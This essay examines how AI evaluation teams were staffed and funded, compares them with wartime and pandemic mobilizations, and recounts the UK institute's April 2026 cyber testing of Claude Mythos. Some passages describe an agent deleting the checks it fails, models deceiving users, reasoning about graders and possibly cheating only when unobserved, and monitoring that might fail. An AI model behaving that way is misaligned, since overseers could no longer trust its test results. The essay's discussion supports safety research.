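The Alignment Project depends on people outside AI companies being able to do useful alignment research. Irving doubted this when he left DeepMind. He thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because the work he most wanted to do needed models and computing power that only companies had. In 2026 he called that view "a bad take" and blamed it partly on his years inside AI companies.

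He still thinks some research is easiest at a company, including work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the inner workings of the best models. He now believes he was wrong to treat such research as the important part of the field. Companies tend to concentrate on what they are best placed to do, and their staff come to think alike, so their safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies. If those strategies fail, it would help if other people had been trying different ones.

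Irving was about to start an independent alignment organisation when he wrote this, so he had a reason to believe it. But he was also admitting that his earlier judgement had been wrong, and he expected his new organisation to make several different bets, none of which he thought especially likely to work.

### Whether testing prepares people for alignment

Someone who builds evaluations usually knows what counts as success. In the software repair example from the first section, the agent either fixes the project or fails, and the engineer can see within minutes whether a change to the scaffold helped. Good software engineers are used to this kind of work.

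Suppose the agent keeps deleting the checks it fails, and a researcher trains it until it stops doing so in every test. It may have learned not to cheat, or only not to cheat when it is likely to be caught. More of the same tests can't distinguish between the two, so the researcher needs a new method, and nobody can say in advance what it would be or how long it would take to find.

Irving made a similar point about the companies' plans for preventing loss of control. The companies hope that monitoring and other practical measures will keep AI systems in check long enough for those systems to help find better solutions. He thought that with current methods nobody could be confident the plan would work until it had, and he worried that the measures might all fail for the same underlying reason. On this view, hiring engineers who can build good tests is little evidence of whether a government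 could hire people to solve alignment, because engineering experience does not cover the hard part of alignment.

MATS divides researchers into three types, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. "Connectors" define new research agendas, "iterators" develop existing agendas through experiments, and "amplifiers" help research teams grow. An evaluation team can do a great deal with iterators, since the threat models already define what to test. Alignment research needs iterators too, but it depends more on a few people who can find a promising question.

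The main reply is that testers learn things alignment researchers need. They read many transcripts, see how models misbehave, and learn to tell a real change in behaviour from a fault in the scaffold. In the cheating example, the missing piece is itself an evaluation in which the agent believes nobody will catch it. An experienced tester might be better placed to design it than a theorist who has never watched an agent look for a way round the rules.

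Apollo Research's history gives this reply some support. Apollo began by showing that a model could deceive its users, and later worked with OpenAI on training that reduced such behaviour. By 2026 it was asking whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. Both are alignment questions, and years of testing helped Apollo to ask them. But most of its founders were already alignment researchers, so Apollo is weak evidence that testing leads other people into alignment research.

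Recruits who arrived without a safety background would be better evidence, and the table includes two, Schoen and Remedios. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen discusses how training affects the way models reason, including when they reason about how a grader will judge them. Hobbhahn believes Schoen has probably read more of models' raw reasoning than anyone else. Remedios has joined a fellowship at Anthropic, where he does control research on its coding agent, and he still works at the UK institute the rest of the time.

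Both men moved from ordinary engineering to a job at an evaluator, and then into research on misaligned behaviour. The route therefore exists, but two cases are too few to show how common it is, and it is unclear from their biographies whether either man was already interested in safety when he applied. Both also seem to have worked more on developing existing research agendas than on founding new ones.

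That may be enough to make mainstream engineers useful, because safety organisations have historically wanted iterators most. This demand is starting to change as organisations grow and AI coding agents take over more of the engineering. If this continues, the skill testers can most easily bring to alignment will become less valuable, and the ability to choose good questions will matter more. Evaluation work might still teach that ability, but there is much less evidence that it does.

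A good study of whether testers moved into alignment research would follow engineers who joined these teams without a safety background and record what they were doing three years later. None of the teams has published a study like this.

### Where leavers went

None of the teams publishes a list of former staff and their new jobs, so the known cases are mostly those of prominent people. Of the people who left the UK institute and whose destinations are known, most went to universities, non-profits or their own projects, but at least two technical staff went to OpenAI.

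People also commonly moved the other way, from AI companies and research non-profits to evaluators. Greenblatt was at Redwood Research in July 2025 and on METR's technical staff by November 2026, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined the UK institute. People seem to have moved among companies, non-profits and government teams, and working at an evaluator did not commit them to a career in testing.

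The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had all come from AI safety institutes or independent evaluators. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists Korbak and Jasmine Wang at the UK institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo, where he was a founding member. At OpenAI, Wang and Balesni worked on alignment and Korbak was on the safety team, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

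At least two of these three testers were returning to alignment, or something close to it, when they joined OpenAI. Korbak had written his doctorate on reinforcement learning from human feedback and had trained models to be honest at Anthropic, and Balesni had been a MATS fellow.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face that summer. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*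 (2026) reports that Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. A former tester inside a company knows what an outside team needs to see and can help them get the right records. Others in that position may now be more careful about what they share. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

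On 8 October, the day the three wrote their letter, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice goes further than Irving's view. Irving thinks independent research deserves more credit, but he accepts that some safety work is best done inside a company. If most safety-minded staff left, the companies would have fewer people able to do that work, and METR would have fewer knowledgeable people to deal with there.

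But an exodus would supply the experienced researchers that evaluators struggle to recruit. METR could have hired them that autumn, but neither government institute appeared to be hiring technical staff.

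## The build-out compared with wartime and pandemic mobilizations

By late 2026 the UK institute, the US institute, METR and Apollo probably had fewer than 200 technical staff combined, whereas a single American radar laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people in 1945. The AI teams also differed a good deal from one another, and these differences give some idea of what limited their growth.

| | UK institute | US institute | METR | Apollo |
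|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | June 2023, as the Taskforce | Announced November 2023 | 2022, as ARC Evals | May 2023 |
| Staff around the end of 2023 | 23 technical | None known | 3 engineers, plus researchers | 7 full-time posts |
| Staff in 2024 | Over 30 technical (May) | Not published | About 12 technical (May) | 15 posts (May), up to 20 (December) |
| Staff in 2026 | Over 100 technical | 20–30 in all | 25–27 technical | Not published |
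| Money | £66 million a year (about $89 million) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | $71 million pledged in the six months to August 2026 | $1.5 million starting grant; private investment from 2026 |
| Top advertised pay | £145,000 (about $196,000) | $195,200 | About $579,000 | No figure; "uncompetitive" in 2024 |
| First published results | 11 months (5 to the Bletchley Park demonstrations) | 12 months | 15 months at most | 5 months (a Bletchley Park demonstration) |
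| Changes at the top | Same chair; at least three directors | Three directors gone; acting head since July 2026 | Barnes to Abele in 2024, and back by 2026 | None |

The American staff figure comes from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. That figure and Apollo's figures include all full-time employees, so they overstate the number of technical staff.

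The teams differed much more in funding and pay than in speed. Apollo and the Taskforce both had work to present at Bletchley Park within about five months of starting. The two governments published their first joint pre-release evaluation in November 2024, although Britain had started five months earlier and had a larger technical team.

### What AI companies paid for similar work

AI companies were recruiting for much the same skills at the same time.

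| Employer | Work | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Technical jobs at all levels | £65,000–£145,000 (about $88,000–$196,000) |
| US institute | Research scientist | $120,579–$195,200 |
| METR | Application security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher on cyber risks | $380,000–$500,000, plus shares |
| Anthropic | Cyber red team | $320,000–$850,000 |

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* is the closest match to an evaluator's job, since the work includes designing experiments to find out what AI agents can do in realistic attacks. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* is more about building safeguards, but it also involves testing them.

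Anthropic's lowest salary was 64% above the US institute's highest, and bonuses could not close the gap. According to the America First Policy Institute, a federal employee on the ordinary pay scale can earn at most $250,600 a year, including awards and bonuses, unless the government's personnel office makes an exception for a critical post. The think tank also cites figures showing that the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000.

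Total pay at the UK's AI Security Institute seems to have stayed the same in 2026, while it rose at METR. The institute's *Expression of Interest* lists a top-level base salary of £74,605, about 4% more than in the advert that closed in June. The technical allowance is smaller by the same amount, so the total is still £145,000.

METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies, and the advertised ranges support this. The maximum salary in METR's listing *Platform Engineer, Application Security* is higher than OpenAI's, though well below Anthropic's. METR also cannot offer shares, which remains a large difference.

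### Money, hiring rules, backing and access

Funding explains much of the difference in size between the UK and US government teams. The UK institute had at least three times as many technical staff as the US institute and about six times the annual funding, counting half the American loan in the US figure.

METR is the exception. It could afford many more people but had only about a quarter as many technical staff as the UK institute, though its top salary was nearly three times as high. It did attract some good applicants. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes recent hires from leading doctoral programmes and contractors who took permanent jobs. It could presumably have grown faster by lowering its standards. But the UK institute built a larger team on much lower pay, so pay alone cannot explain the difference.

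Hiring rules probably affect who joins more than how quickly they join. The America First Policy Institute says most of AI developers' staff are foreign nationals. It gives no source, but even if the share is only a third, the US AI safety institute's citizenship rule excludes a large part of the most experienced workforce. Many of the remaining candidates would have to sell shares in technology companies before joining.

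Political backing had the biggest effect on what the public saw. Both institutes changed directors repeatedly, but in Britain Hogarth stayed on as chair and the institute kept publishing. The American institute kept testing but stopped publishing, so the public saw almost none of its work.

The effect of model access is easier to isolate. In April 2026 the UK institute had access to an Anthropic model and produced some of the most widely cited test results of the year. In September it was refused access to a successor, so it had no test results of its own for that model. Its budget and tools had changed little in those five months.

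Access therefore seems to have mattered most to what a team could find out, and pay seems to have mattered less than the pay gap would suggest. Four teams are too few to measure these effects precisely, especially since governments tend to give money and political support to the same projects.

### Three earlier mobilizations

Hogarth praised Ollie Ilott's "General Groves" energy, suggesting a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which Groves ran. Ministers preferred to compare the AI Taskforce with the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020.

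| Effort | Began | Largest staff | Early result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Radiation Laboratory | October 1940 | Nearly 4,000, in 1945 | First echoes from a rooftop radar, January 1941 | 3 months |
| Los Alamos | March 1943 | Over 2,000, in mid-1945 | First nuclear test, July 1945 | 28 months |
| UK Vaccine Taskforce | April 2020 | About 200 | First vaccination outside a trial, December 2020 | Under 8 months |

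The Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, began a few weeks after a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, which made compact and precise radar possible. Most of the first recruits were nuclear physicists who knew little about radar, and the organisers found some of them at a physics conference that MIT happened to be hosting. The laboratory had a few dozen staff by the end of 1940. By 1943 aircraft were using its equipment to hunt submarines.

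Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, outgrew its plans almost immediately. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, first thought 50 scientists and 50 technicians would be enough, and Groves tripled the estimate to 300. More than 2,000 people worked there by the first test.

Of these mobilizations, the Vaccine Taskforce most resembled the AI Taskforce. Its chair, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who took no salary and reported to the Prime Minister, as Hogarth later did. Its size is uncertain because it mixed officials, industry specialists and consultants, but 200 people is a reasonable estimate.

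The Radiation Laboratory's growth gives a rough idea of what a much faster AI build-out would have involved. If it had about 30 people at the start of 1941, its staff doubled roughly every eight months until the end of the war. The UK institute's technical team doubled about every 16 months between early 2024 and late 2026. At the wartime rate, it would have grown from 23 researchers to about 400 over the same period. The institute spends about £660,000 a year for each technical employee, including computing, grants and everyone else's salaries, so a team of 400 might cost around £260 million a year. Britain could afford that, but it is less clear where the institute would find the additional 300 people.

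### Where the comparison fails

The first physicists at the Radiation Laboratory, who worked on radar, are the closest parallel to the AI recruits. They volunteered, changing jobs because of a threat that had not yet reached their country. The laboratory opened 14 months before the United States entered the war, but President Roosevelt had declared a limited national emergency in 1939, and Germany's victories in 1940 had made the danger obvious. The army later drafted young men with technical training and sent many of them to Los Alamos as soldiers.

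The physicists also had few better offers. Most worked at universities, which gave them leave and expected them back, and the laboratories generally paid them about what they had been earning. A leading AI researcher who chooses the UK institute over Anthropic may give up more than $650,000 a year in salary. The companies with the most researchers to lend also make the models that the institutes test, and they are competing to build the next one.

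The earlier projects had far more money. Los Alamos cost about $74 million up to the end of 1945, or around $1.3 billion in today's money. Its average annual cost, adjusted for inflation, was about five times the UK institute's annual budget. Los Alamos accounted for only a small part of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion. By December 2020 the British government expected to spend up to £11.7 billion on buying, making and distributing Covid vaccines, 117 times its initial funding for the AI Taskforce.

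Ilott may have been as energetic as Groves, but he had less authority. Within days of taking charge, Groves obtained the highest priority rating for scarce materials. Ilott had the Prime Minister's support but had to work within the same spending controls and appointment rules as other officials.

The Vaccine Taskforce had less authority than Groves, but manufacturers gave it information and reserved doses because the government was offering to buy vaccines, often before anyone knew whether they would work. The AI institutes mostly rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. They can offer useful test results, but a company can release its model without those results.

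Earlier teams could also tell more clearly when they had succeeded. Radar engineers could check whether a set detected aircraft, and vaccine developers had trial results. Evaluators' work has no comparable end point, because the next model may be too capable for the tests they have just built.

In each of these efforts, however, people moved quickly onto problems that smaller groups had already made tractable. British physicists had built the magnetron before the Radiation Laboratory opened. Scientists had been studying nuclear fission for four years when the first of them moved to Los Alamos. Oxford researchers had worked for years on the type of vaccine that they adapted for Covid. AI evaluators had much less earlier work to build on in 2023, which probably slowed them down more than any hiring rule did.

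### Six days in April 2026

The best test of the new teams' readiness came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, the company withheld it from the public and gave it to about 40 organisations so that they could repair their systems first. The Star reported that the UK institute released its findings six days later. The institute may have had the model before the announcement, so the testing may have taken longer than six days.

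The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These exercises test separate skills, whereas a real attack requires many steps across several computers. The institute had therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

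With only ten attempts, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 60%. This matters little for the main finding, because three complete attacks are enough to show that the model could carry one out.

The institute had been building these tests since 2023, starting with simple questions to chatbots and adding harder exercises as models improved. A team assembled in April 2026 could have run public hacking exercises on Mythos within days, but it would not have had the ranges, or the years of comparable results needed to judge whether Mythos was a real advance.

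The institute also acknowledged that its results did not show whether Mythos could break into a well-protected network, because its ranges had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

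Five weeks later the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, since the standard error on the difference is about 21 percentage points. Finishing Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence of progress.

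The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in February 2026 the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7, and that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Officials used the institute's work on Mythos, and Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the results received wide attention in the British government and others. Britain's counterparts to the US National Security Agency (NSA) also said they had access to the model through the institute, according to Axios.

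### Washington's response

The United States also had a permanent testing team, which seems to have started promptly. Axios reported that by 21 April the US institute was testing Mythos and the NSA was using it. The NSA did so even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The US institute seems to have published nothing comparable to the British results, so outsiders cannot judge what it found. It was still publishing on other models, and *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) cites its 1 May evaluation of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro.

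According to the Institute for Progress, the White House hastily set up a task force across agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. The US institute already ran the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The White House may have wanted more senior people, but it still had to organise them after the model existed.

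| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 13 April | The UK institute publishes its first results |
| Mid-April | The White House and Anthropic discuss access for federal agencies |
| 21 April | The main civilian cyber agency, CISA, still has no access |
| 13 May | The UK institute publishes results for a newer version |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on testing models' cyber abilities |
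| June | CISA gets access |
| 12 June | The White House bars foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models |
| 6 July | Sources say CISA is using Mythos to check government software |

The response was weakest at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal systems, power plants and banks from hackers. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) reported that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said the agency lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers as it once would have. In May its acting director told employees it planned to hire more than 300 people for critical jobs.

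Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had full access to the model by June, but the White House had not set clear rules for using it. Technology chiefs at other agencies also complained about the lack of direction. Three months after Anthropic's announcement, Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) reported that CISA was searching government software for flaws that spies and criminals could exploit.

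The executive order of 2 June was meant to make the next response more orderly. It set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers, so the public may learn less about the next model than it learned from Britain about Mythos.

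Ten days later, when the White House barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic temporarily suspended both models for everyone, including American cyber defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among security and technology companies, some of which had hoped to use the models to find and fix flaws.

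### A permanent team or a larger surge

The events of spring 2026 support the case for standing capacity. Britain had already recruited evaluators, built the ranges and tested earlier models, which nobody could have done in six days. Its results were available while American agencies were still asking whether they could use the model.

The comparison between the two countries is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the United States also had permanent institutions, including an evaluation team, the cyber agency CISA and the NSA. CISA's problems came partly from staff cuts, but also from the President's distrust of the agency and the administration's feud with Anthropic, and more evaluators would not have resolved either dispute. Britain's advantage was a permanent team that its government was willing to use and a company was willing to let in.

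A permanent team is also a continuing expense. The Institute for Progress assumes that evaluations can run for many years once built, freeing staff for other work. That may be true of some tests, but models beat both of the UK institute's ranges within five weeks of Mythos's announcement, and METR's tasks were nearly too easy within weeks of their release. The UK institute said in April that it would build ranges with active defenders, so the engineers who built the old ones still had plenty of work.

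The argument for relying on a surge is that Mythos was a small emergency. It caused no disaster, and neither government announced a mass recruitment of AI researchers. The response in spring 2026 therefore cannot show how many people would volunteer after a disaster such as an AI-enabled attack that shut down hospitals across a country. After such an attack, the government might suspend pay limits and require companies to provide access, and companies might release staff as universities did in 1940.

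Far more people are already interested than the teams can employ. In December 2025 the US government announced the Tech Force, which places groups of 1,000 technical fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. The Radiation Laboratory is also an encouraging precedent, since its physicists built a working radar within months of taking up an unfamiliar subject.

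But expressing interest takes almost no effort, and the Tech Force covers technical work in general. METR's difficulty in recruiting suggests that few applicants could lead an evaluation. An AI emergency would also make the best people harder to hire. The war gave physicists a reason to leave their universities, but during a wave of AI-driven attacks, AI companies, banks and hospitals would compete with the government for the same engineers.

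Newcomers also need people to teach them. If each experienced evaluator could supervise three recruits, the UK institute could absorb about 300 people in an emergency and the US institute fewer than 100, however many volunteered. The size of the permanent team would therefore limit the surge, at least for the first few months.

The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve that would combine the two approaches, starting with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon. Members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. The reserve could give them security clearances and practice with the government's tools before a crisis, at much less cost than employing them full time. It would work best for engineers from outside the leading AI companies, because a reservist employed by Anthropic, for example, could hardly judge its models independently, despite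 knowing more about them than almost anyone in government.
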